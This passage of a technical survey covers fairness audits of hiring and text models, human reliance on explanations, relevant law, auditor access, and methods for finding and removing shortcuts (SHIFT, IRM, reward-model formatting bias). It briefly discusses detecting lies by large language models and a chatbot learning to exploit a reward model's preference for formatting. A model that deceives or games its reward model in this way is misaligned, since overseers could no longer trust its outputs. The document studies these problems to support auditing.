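Balkır and colleagues also point out that most formal fairness criteria concern outcomes, whereas explanations concern the process that leads to them. The process can be unfair even when the outcomes are equal. Suppose half the men and half the women have a degree but little experience, and the rest have long experience but no degree. A screener that interviews the men with degrees and the women with experience selects 50% of each group. It satisfies demographic parity, but it rejects a woman with a degree when it would have interviewed a man with one.

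A test with paired names could miss this too. Changing a man's name to a woman's would turn acceptance into rejection for applicants with degrees and rejection into acceptance for those without. Because the flips would balance, McNemar's test would show no effect. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to check how many decisions had flipped and for which applicants.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. The auditor computes how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a classifier to predict the applicant's group from these contributions alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the model does not treat the groups equally in Ferrara's sense. In the example, having a degree would contribute positively for men and negatively for women, so the classifier would easily tell the two groups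 apart.

This is a good use of explanations because it covers many decisions and looks for something that selection rates can't show. But the classifier could also succeed if the screener applied one rule to everyone and more women than men had employment gaps. Ferrara's definition counts such indirect dependence as unequal treatment. An auditor who thinks some group differences are legitimate would have to examine which contributions let the classifier identify the group.

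### Training for fairness or for plausible explanations

If good explanations and fairness went together, a developer could improve one by working on the other. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on two sets of English texts:

- **Biographies:** 10,000 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In the training data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. The model had to predict the occupation. For 100 biographies, people had marked the words that indicate it.
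- **Court cases:** 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to predict which of five articles a state had violated. Brandl and colleagues compared cases against Eastern European states with the rest. A program, not a person, had picked out the relevant paragraphs.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, in nine ways. One was ordinary training. Five methods aimed at fairness: adding copies of examples from the smaller group, replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones, giving more weight to the group with larger errors, and two penalties on overconfident predictions. The other three, which aimed at plausible explanations, made the model select a limited part of the text and predict from that alone, so the selection had to contain everything the prediction used.

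Brandl and colleagues defined fairness as equal performance across groups. They scored each group by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per category and averages those scores. They also measured how much of the text marked as relevant was among the parts the model ranked highest. The table gives results for five of the nine methods.

| Training method | Biographies: gap between men and women | Biographies: agreement with marked text | Court cases: gap between groups of states | Court cases: agreement with marked text |
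|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 52.0% | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| Neutral names and pronouns | 4.2 | 48.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Penalty on large output scores | 1.0 | 49.4% | 2.9 | 49.9% |
| Original text-selection method | 1.7 | 45.7% | 0.6 | 57.1% |
| Newest text-selection method | 3.0 | 50.7% | 0.8 | 50.9% |

The penalty on large output scores halved the gap for biographies, but the model's agreement with the human markings fell. For court cases, the original text-selection method agreed much better with the marked paragraphs, but the gap grew slightly. Across all the methods, the correlation between gap and agreement is about −0.05 for biographies and −0.08 for court cases. Brandl and colleagues also measured whether the highlighted text was enough to support the prediction, and this didn't improve with fairness either.

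Fairness methods often failed at their own aim. Replacing names and pronouns made gender harder to detect in the model's representation, lowering a probe's accuracy from 93.2% to 65.4%, but it produced the largest gap between men and women. The same method was the only one that worked in an artificial test where every nurse and psychologist in the training data was a woman and everyone else was a man. Its F1 score for male nurses was 61.5, while the other methods reported for this test scored zero. Explanations were informative in this extreme case because they showed that the other models put high weights on words such as "she" and "Mrs". Explanations can therefore expose a crude dependence on gender, but they did not help identify the smaller gaps in the real data.

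Brandl and colleagues' study is evidence against assuming that a model is fair because its explanations are plausible, but it covers only one small model. In the studies of larger models discussed earlier, Karvonen and Marks, and Arcuschin and colleagues, found that the models' written reasoning rarely or never mentioned race or gender, even though the decisions depended on them. Those findings are consistent with the same caution, but neither group trained models for fairness or for better explanations, so their studies don't repeat Brandl and colleagues' experiment.

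### People who decide with an explanation in view

In practice a recruiter may make the final decision, and an explanation might help them overrule a model's unfair recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 600 people a model's recommendations and asked them to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. The model made six mistakes, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

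*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, describes a study in which all participants saw the same recommendations from a model. One group saw highlighting on words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband", another saw it on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and a third saw no highlighting. Highlighting did not change the accuracy of people's decisions. Those who saw gendered words highlighted thought the model less fair and overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points compared with those who saw job-related words highlighted. But they were no better at telling its mistakes from its correct recommendations.

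Even so, the difference in error rates between men and women shrank when people saw gendered words, and grew when they saw job-related ones. The set of biographies shows how the difference can shrink without any gain in accuracy. The model mislabels three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 points. Suppose a participant changes two of the model's answers from "teacher" to "professor", one for a woman who is a professor and one for a woman who is a teacher. The first woman's label is now right and the second's is now wrong, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. But the gap among professors falls to 50 points, and the gap among teachers falls from 75 to about 42, so the decisions are fairer by this measure.

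Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, analysed answers from 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. A model also made a prediction for each applicant, and the researchers had deliberately trained it on data biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. When participants were given an explanation, it showed how much each feature had pushed the model's prediction towards "complete" or "late".

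Explanations made people more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the profile stated gender, but had no significant effect on how fair the model seemed when the profile gave only the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who saw none, which made their decisions less fair. Some participants adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, writing that a woman who attended one "didn't go to a good college".

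Explanations also raised accuracy, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Goyal and colleagues added gender to real loan records in a way that linked being a woman with late repayment, and they estimated the correct answers from that link. Agreeing with the biased model therefore tended to count as correct.

After ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had accepted women at a much lower rate. Some also learned which universities were associated with women. The effects depended on whether people had explanations as well:

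| What participants saw | Effect of telling them about the bias |
|---|---|
| Gender, no explanations | No significant change |
| University, no explanations | With the list of women's colleges, more people called the model unfair, but decisions were no fairer |
| Gender, with explanations | People accepted more women, but the ratio of acceptance rates did not rise significantly |
| University, with explanations | People rated the model as less fair and made fairer decisions |

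The improvement in the last row is relative to people's own earlier decisions, which explanations had made less fair. People who had both the explanations and the warning were more aware of the unfairness than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. One participant dismissed the warning, reasoning that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Explanations that openly showed gender led people to counter the stereotype in the biography study, but in the loan study people accepted fewer women. A likely reason for the difference is that the loan explanations also gave respectable reasons for refusal, such as the size of the loan, whereas the gendered highlighting gave none. The studies also measured fairness differently, one by error rates and the other by acceptance rates. Both used members of the public and simple models, and experienced recruiters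 may behave differently. In both studies, noticing unfairness and correcting it did not reliably go together, so an employer can't cite a recruiter's access to explanations as evidence that the final decisions are fair.

### Explanations of unequal quality

An explanation may also serve some groups worse than others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that researchers should study this as a problem in its own right. They cite earlier evidence that explanations are of lower quality for demographic minorities. Deck and colleagues discuss the same concern in terms of fidelity, how closely an explanation matches what the model does. If explanations matched the screener's behaviour for 95% of men and 80% of women, an auditor relying on them would be wrong about women four times as often as about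 men.

Popoola and Sheppard propose that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same kind of explanation, whatever their group. In symbols,

P(E | X_rel, A = a) = P(E | X_rel, A = b),

where E is the explanation, X_rel the relevant features and A the protected attribute. They illustrate a violation with two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the explanation penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

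Their condition makes the idea precise, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant. If employment gaps count as relevant, the condition compares women who have gaps only with men who have them, so it doesn't account for more women having gaps. Equal explanations may also be more useful to some groups than to others. Popoola and Sheppard want every group to be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, and they note that no existing measure captures this.

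### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool in the city unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The audit must fall within one year of the tool's use, and information about it must be public. Enforcement was set to begin on July 5, 2023 (Epstein Becker & Green, *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, 2023).

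The audits use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. In Goyal and colleagues' loan study, the model accepted 40% of women and 60% of men. The impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, which is below four-fifths. Anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' gender can calculate this without an explanation of any decision or access to the model.

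However, the calculation is reliable only with enough applicants. Participants in the loan study saw two sets of ten applicants, and in each set the model had accepted two of the five women and three of the five men. Accepting one more woman in a set would have raised its ratio to 1. Ferrara therefore recommends a statistical test suited to the size of each group instead of a fixed threshold. Even with a reliable ratio, an auditor can't tell what caused a gap without testing what the decisions depend on.

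The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Developers of such systems must check their data for possible bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so employers can find the date that applies in the Act's current text.

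A right to an explanation may help a rejected applicant challenge a factual mistake, such as a missing qualification. But an explanation of one decision can't establish a pattern across groups. The human overseer the Act envisages is in much the same position as the participants in the loan study, and may need to see selection rates as well as the reasons for each decision.

### What access an auditor needs

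Auditors often ask for access to a model's internals, and companies resist because access could expose trade secrets or private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) measured how much this access helps compared with more queries or computing power. Their first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average prediction, a form of demographic parity.

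They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate the gaps. Each auditor could make between 4 and 100 queries. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw its raw scores and one or more of its internal layers. The auditors ranged from about 500 to 200,000 parameters.

| Extra resource | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
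|---|---|
| More queries (for auditors with 10,000 parameters or more) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger auditor | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More access to the model's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

Access was much more valuable in the second task, detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query. An auditor that saw only the reported prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Access to raw scores or to the internal layers nearest the input and output helped. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. Auditors trained on 100 examples with that layer slightly outperformed those trained on 3,000 examples without any internal layer.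 All the auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

The fairness result comes from simple classifiers with five numerical inputs, including the protected attribute. A résumé screener reads free text, and its auditor may first have to infer each applicant's group. Goyal, Cen and Ho also tested only how well an auditor can measure a gap, not how well the auditor can find its cause. Steering the screener along a gender direction still requires access to its weights.

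An auditor who wants to measure selection rates could therefore drop a request for the weights in exchange for more queries. That would be a bad trade if the auditor had reason to doubt that the company was reporting the screener's real decisions.

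## Finding and removing shortcuts that fail on new data

Selection and error rates describe how a screener treats this year's applicants, but the employer also needs it to work on next year's. It may fail on them if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other data.

The best-known shortcuts in text come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences for MNLI, a widely used training set, and they often used a negative word when they needed a contradiction. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction". If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. A model that treats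 "never" as a sign of contradiction will gain accuracy on MNLI but mislabel "The shop is always open" and "The shop never closes", where the second sentence follows from the first.

Word overlap is another shortcut. In MNLI, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from the first. To test for this shortcut, the test set HANS includes pairs where the second sentence repeats the words but does not follow, such as "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer". BERT scored over 80% on new MNLI pairs but only about 52% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

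A developer who wants to deal with shortcuts has four things to do:

1. Find candidates, which are features that predict the label but that a person would not accept as a reason for it.
2. Confirm that the model relies on them, by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes.
3. Remove them from the text, from the activations or through further training.
4. Test the new model on data where the feature no longer goes with the label.

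### From patterns in the data to patterns the model uses

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole procedure. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A program runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. Ten patterns passed this test for MNLI, including three kinds of word overlap and two kinds of negation.

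A pattern in the data may have no influence on the model. One check that takes little compute is to test the model on examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. If BERT answers "contradiction" more often for non-contradictory sentence pairs with "never" than for those without it, the word may be misleading the model. But the pairs may also differ in other ways, so Ravuru and Srivastava then have a language model edit the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. A second language model checks that the edit does both. They count the pattern as a confirmed shortcut if the edits lower the tested model's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount that also exceeds a small minimum.

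BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a similar model with more training, relied on six and ignored three patterns for contradiction that misled BERT. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern had an odds ratio of 10. An analyst who looked only at the correlations would have wrongly reported it as a serious fault in both models.

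The confirmation step also produced sensible results on film reviews. The search found words that strongly predict a positive or negative rating, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed this step. Such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect, so they are not shortcuts.

In an audit of 100 edits, the correct answer stayed the same in only 94. When several patterns occur in one text, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's contribution. The method also cannot find a shortcut that nobody can write as a rule, such as a confident tone in a résumé.

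To remove a shortcut, the developer can use the same code to sort the training examples into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negative word, and then retrain the model so that the pattern no longer helps. The best of several retraining methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Erasing the shortcut directions with LEACE was a poor substitute because it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by about 15 points.

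A second task was detecting toxic comments, where mentioning a group such as Muslims can become a shortcut for "toxic". Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities and reported the lowest of the 16 figures. Retraining only the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised this lowest figure from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. The search found six of the eight identities without being given them but missed "male" and "female", so a developer with a legal duty to check gender should still add it by hand.

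### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An analyst might read explanations of the model's decisions and look for anything odd, instead of searching the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, one model learned to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, and every training image from before puberty carried a hospital tag.

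To verify that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that the model had not classified as "before puberty". They counted the model as relying on the tag if it then moved more than 85% of these images to that class. A normal model moved fewer than 10%.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. One highlights the parts of the image that influenced the decision, another rates the importance of concepts the user has listed, and the third retrieves the most influential training images. Highlighting and concept ratings could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it and therefore chose to explain a tagged image or list the tag as a concept. Someone without that suspicion would probably not do either. Neither method reliably revealed a blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

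Highlighting also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the planted tag. On a dog-breed task, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for a normal model. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could not tell which of the two models relied on it.

Finally, they asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned gave the model with the shortcut a median of 3 whichever kind of explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept ratings rejected it, with a median of 2.

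*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explainers when the shortcut is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments also cover only images, though they cite a similar study of text, which found that the success of highlighting depends on the task and the shortcut. The main difficulty they identify still applies to text, as with the auditor who reads explanations for 20 random résumés and never sees the one phrase that matters. An analyst therefore needs a list of candidate shortcuts from another person or method.

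### SHIFT, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply such a list because it learns its latents before anyone suspects a particular shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents in a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They tested it on a case where ordinary methods have little information to use.

The training data contained short professional biographies of only male professors and female nurses. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the two professions using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Gender and profession coincided in every training example, so the labels didn't indicate which of the two the classifier should learn.

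**Finding the circuit.** They looked for the latents that most affected the classifier's accuracy. For a latent with value a and a measure of performance m, the effect on a text x is

m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x).

Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so they estimated the effect from slopes. If a latent has the value 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of the latent, setting it to zero should change m by about −0.6. Because the slope may vary as the latent moves toward zero, they averaged it over ten points. This left a circuit of 67 latents.

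The researchers read texts that strongly activated each latent and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted feminine language in biographies of women.

They ablated the 55 latents by setting them to zero, then measured accuracy on a balanced dataset with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

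**Retraining.** They trained the classifier again on the original biographies of male professors and female nurses, with the latents still at zero.

In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers that agree with the person's gender, where 50% means the answers don't depend on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
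|---|---|---|---|
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on similarity to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

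SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that separate gender from profession. Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically with such labels. Using neurons instead of latents worked much worse, and the researchers could not interpret neurons well enough to mark them by hand.

The result also held on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, but most of the accuracy gain came from retraining. Ablation alone raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, well below the 90.2% of the classifier trained on a list of concepts. Retraining then raised it to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random latents had almost no effect.

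SHIFT does not require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but this experiment did not really test that advantage, because the people who marked the latents had planted the gender shortcut themselves. Adebayo and colleagues found that knowing the shortcut in advance makes a large difference. A test with annotators who know only that the task is to identify professions would be more convincing.

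The baselines also omit the simplest remedy, replacing names and gendered words before training. In the similar experiment by Brandl and colleagues, only models trained this way recognised male nurses when every nurse in the training data was a woman. SHIFT has a clearer advantage for shortcuts spread over many words, or that an editor would not think to remove.

### The benchmark based on SHIFT

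*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, turned the experiment into a score. It replaces the human judge with a probe for the unwanted feature, ablates the latents that contribute most to that probe, and computes

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier without the bias. The score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for the Pythia figures in the table. It is 1 if ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut and 0 if it recovered none. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses this score and adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so that only the chosen latents change.

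In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that better SAEs often don't get higher scores. He scored SAEs at many points during training. When the test ablated 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten latents, scores still fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial data with known true features, scores from ablating many latents were negatively correlated with the SAE's real quality.

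The score is also noisy. Repeated runs on the same SAE varied so much that, with 500 latents, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.09 for a single run of each to distinguish them, and the average score was only 0.35. Chanin concludes that nobody should use this score to evaluate SAEs. His audit is a reason not to choose an SAE for SHIFT by its rank on this test, but it isn't evidence against SHIFT itself, where people chose the latents and the researchers measured accuracy directly.

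### Documentation habits in hospital notes

SHIFT ablates latents after the classifier has learned to use them. A developer can also ablate them during training, so that later layers never learn to rely on them. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this with concept ablation fine-tuning, which uses SAEs to suppress unintended effects of training on a new task, such as gender bias. Mu and Chen (2026) applied the idea to hospital notes in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*.

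Mu and Chen's models read the discharge notes of intensive care patients and predict who will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The templates, separators and standard phrases in these notes may act as shortcuts, like the formatting markers in the earlier example. Mu and Chen trained SAEs on 200,000 notes and had a language model label each latent three times. They suppressed a latent only if all three labels described it as a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality.

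To suppress the latents, they subtract each one's contribution from the activation:

h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j,

where z_j is the value of an artefact latent and d_j its decoder direction. Anything that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the activation, so the method does not lose it.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with deleting the visible artefacts from the notes. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks the patients who died above the others. Only about 4% of the patients died, so a random ranking would score about 0.04. The suppression figures come from a top-k SAE, a common type.

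| Model and layer of the SAE | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from the text | Latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.236 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.236 |

Suppressing latents did at least as well as deleting text in every row, but in two rows the difference was tiny. In the last row, ordinary training did best, although another type of SAE reached 0.252. The choice of latents mattered. ClinicalBERT's predictions improved when Mu and Chen suppressed artefact latents and got worse when they suppressed the same number of mortality latents.

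The study's main gap is that it did not complete the last step of the procedure, testing whether the models hold up elsewhere, because all the notes came from one hospital. The gains at that hospital are also slightly puzzling, since removing shortcuts that worked there should have lowered performance. The suppressed latents may have been mostly noise that the model had overfitted. Mu and Chen call for tests at other institutions. They also warn that an artefact may carry valid clinical information, so experts should review the list before anyone uses such a model on patients.

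### Formatting in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with headings and bold type, the chatbot may learn to add formatting instead of answering correctly. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this bias without retraining the reward model.

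Researchers had a language model write 500 answers in two versions, with the same words in Markdown and in plain text. For each latent of an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE), they computed the average difference between the versions, favouring latents with large and consistent differences. They then ablated the ten latents that best met these criteria whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most of the formatting latents were in the first few layers. One responded to the asterisks that mark bold type, although its automatic label described "sections highlighting key features".

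The test checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting in the easy pairs, the same formatting in the normal pairs, and worse formatting in the hard pairs. The table shows averages over six reward models based on Llama 3.1.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten latents ablated | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
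| Average difference subtracted from activations | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Ablation raised the score on hard pairs by 7.3 points and lowered it on normal pairs by only about one point. The score on easy pairs also fell, as expected, because the model had been able to use formatting to pick the right answer. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on easy and hard pairs, but the gap only shrank from 42 to 30 points, so most of the bias remained. Some of the remaining bias may come from other aspects of style.

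Sun and colleagues overstate the result in the last row when they conclude that a developer needs an SAE for this job. Their alternative subtracts the full formatting difference from every answer, including plain ones, and repeats this at every layer. After this edit, two of the models strongly preferred plain text, scoring about 20% on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones. Sun and colleagues did not try the affine edit that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring models, which would move every answer to the same neutral value along the formatting direction. For Markdown in particular, a developer could also strip the formatting from both answers before scoring them.

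The latents found in one reward model also improved the five others' accuracy on hard pairs, but with a greater loss of accuracy on other pairs than in the first model. On the Tulu model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, while the average over all pairs fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Reusing a list of latents saves work, but each model needs its own test on normal and easy pairs as well as hard ones.

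### Training for features that stay reliable

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) deals with shortcuts without naming any. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as different hospitals or years, and looks for a model that is equally well fitted to all of them. The usual version minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with w = 1.

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and Φ is the model's score. The number w multiplies all the scores, so changing it makes the model more or less confident. The penalty is large when such a change would improve the fit in some environment, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

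Suppose a phrase in a résumé predicts the right label 70% of the time in one year and 90% in another, while relevant experience is right 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training favors the phrase because it is right 80% of the time overall. A model that relies on the phrase with 80% confidence is too confident in the first year and not confident enough in the second. The slope of its loss with respect to w is about 0.14 in the first year and −0.14 in the second, so both years add to the penalty. A model that relies on experience with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both years.

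Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026). They planted three kinds of shortcut in each of three sets of texts. Each shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and pointed to the wrong answer in the test data. IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The table shows the extremes.

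| Task and shortcut | Similar data: ordinary | Similar data: IRM | Reversed shortcut: ordinary | Reversed shortcut: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, inserted word depends on the label (largest gain) | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Film genre, inserted word and label share a hidden cause (smallest gain) | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| News subject, inserted word and label share a hidden cause (largest cost) | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

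The trade is worthwhile only if the shortcut is likely enough to fail. In the news task, IRM gives higher expected accuracy only if the chance of a complete reversal is above about 20%. Real changes are usually milder, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

Grunenwald and colleagues used the same collection of biographies as Marks and colleagues. They paired professions such as physician and nurse, and made gender match the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the stereotype in the test data, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs from 43.4% to 78.8%. Models relied on gender most when the professions were hard to tell apart, and IRM reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals.

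A shortcut that has some meaning of its own was harder to remove without losing accuracy on other reviews. In a set of film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman was inserted mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. An ordinary model was right on 87.0% of reviews where the name fitted the rating and 57.4% where it did not. IRM with a strong penalty narrowed the gap to 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

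IRM can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability varies across environments. Otherwise, it behaves like ordinary training. Earlier researchers, whom Grunenwald and colleagues cite, found that IRM helped little when they used MNLI's natural genres as environments, but worked better when they built environments around a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues also constructed their environments, and they trained only a last layer on top of a small frozen model, so results for a fully trained language model could differ.

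SHIFT was designed for the case where gender and profession coincide in every available example. IRM fails in this case. Retraining on balanced groups also fails, because the data contains no male nurses. A person who can read the features can still decide that the classifier shouldn't rely on gender. When the data does contain exceptions, the developer can often do without an SAE. A few years of applications from several employers may be enough for IRM, and a labelled set in which the shortcut fails can be used directly for training. The classifier trained on balanced biographies was as accurate as the one modified with SHIFT.

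### Deliberate perturbations

Data can also change because someone alters an input on purpose. Many models give a different answer after a small, carefully chosen change that a person would consider irrelevant. One hypothesis is that models do this because they pack many features into few dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

A model with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that the model can represent many more features than that if most of them are inactive on any given input, but that some directions must then overlap, so an active feature slightly changes the readings of others.

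For example, a model might represent five features as directions spread evenly over a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. The model can ignore this interference by treating any reading below 0.4 as zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature have value 1, its reading reaches about 0.62 and the model responds as if the feature were present. Ordinary inputs seldom activate both neighbours, but a deliberate change to the input may do so, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

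Experiments give the hypothesis some support. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that how features overlap predicts the weaknesses of toy models, and extended the experiments to image classifiers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a toy model became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. It also describes an estimate of features per dimension that correlates with vulnerability at about 0.99 and falls when developers train a model to resist adversarial attacks.

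The evidence that superposition makes models vulnerable is weaker for large networks. According to the review, researchers compared these networks' weaknesses with the overlap between their final output classes, but did not recover the features in the intermediate layers. They also varied network width relative to the number of classes. The results support the proposed mechanism but do not show what would happen if a network of the same width kept its features apart. The experiments on toy models and image classifiers show that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but not that it causes every model's vulnerability. It may matter most in models that are short of space to represent features.

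If the hypothesis is right, readable features help less here than with shortcuts. An auditor who finds a latent for "never" can ablate it, but interference comes from overlaps among many features that the model may need for its task. A developer could reduce the overlaps by giving the model more dimensions or fewer features to represent, but the model would then need more computing power or lose accuracy. Since the evidence comes mostly from toy models and images, the developer of a résumé screener would first need to check whether the same mechanism operates in text.

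## Estimating how features of a text affect its readers

Someone who has read a text can't read an edited version as if for the first time, as a model can, so researchers who study readers have to show different texts to different people and compare their responses.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from city council meetings in California, where members of the public comment on local proposals. Each comment in the data has a civility score. A researcher might want to know whether civility makes other people more likely to agree with a comment.

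### Naming the feature

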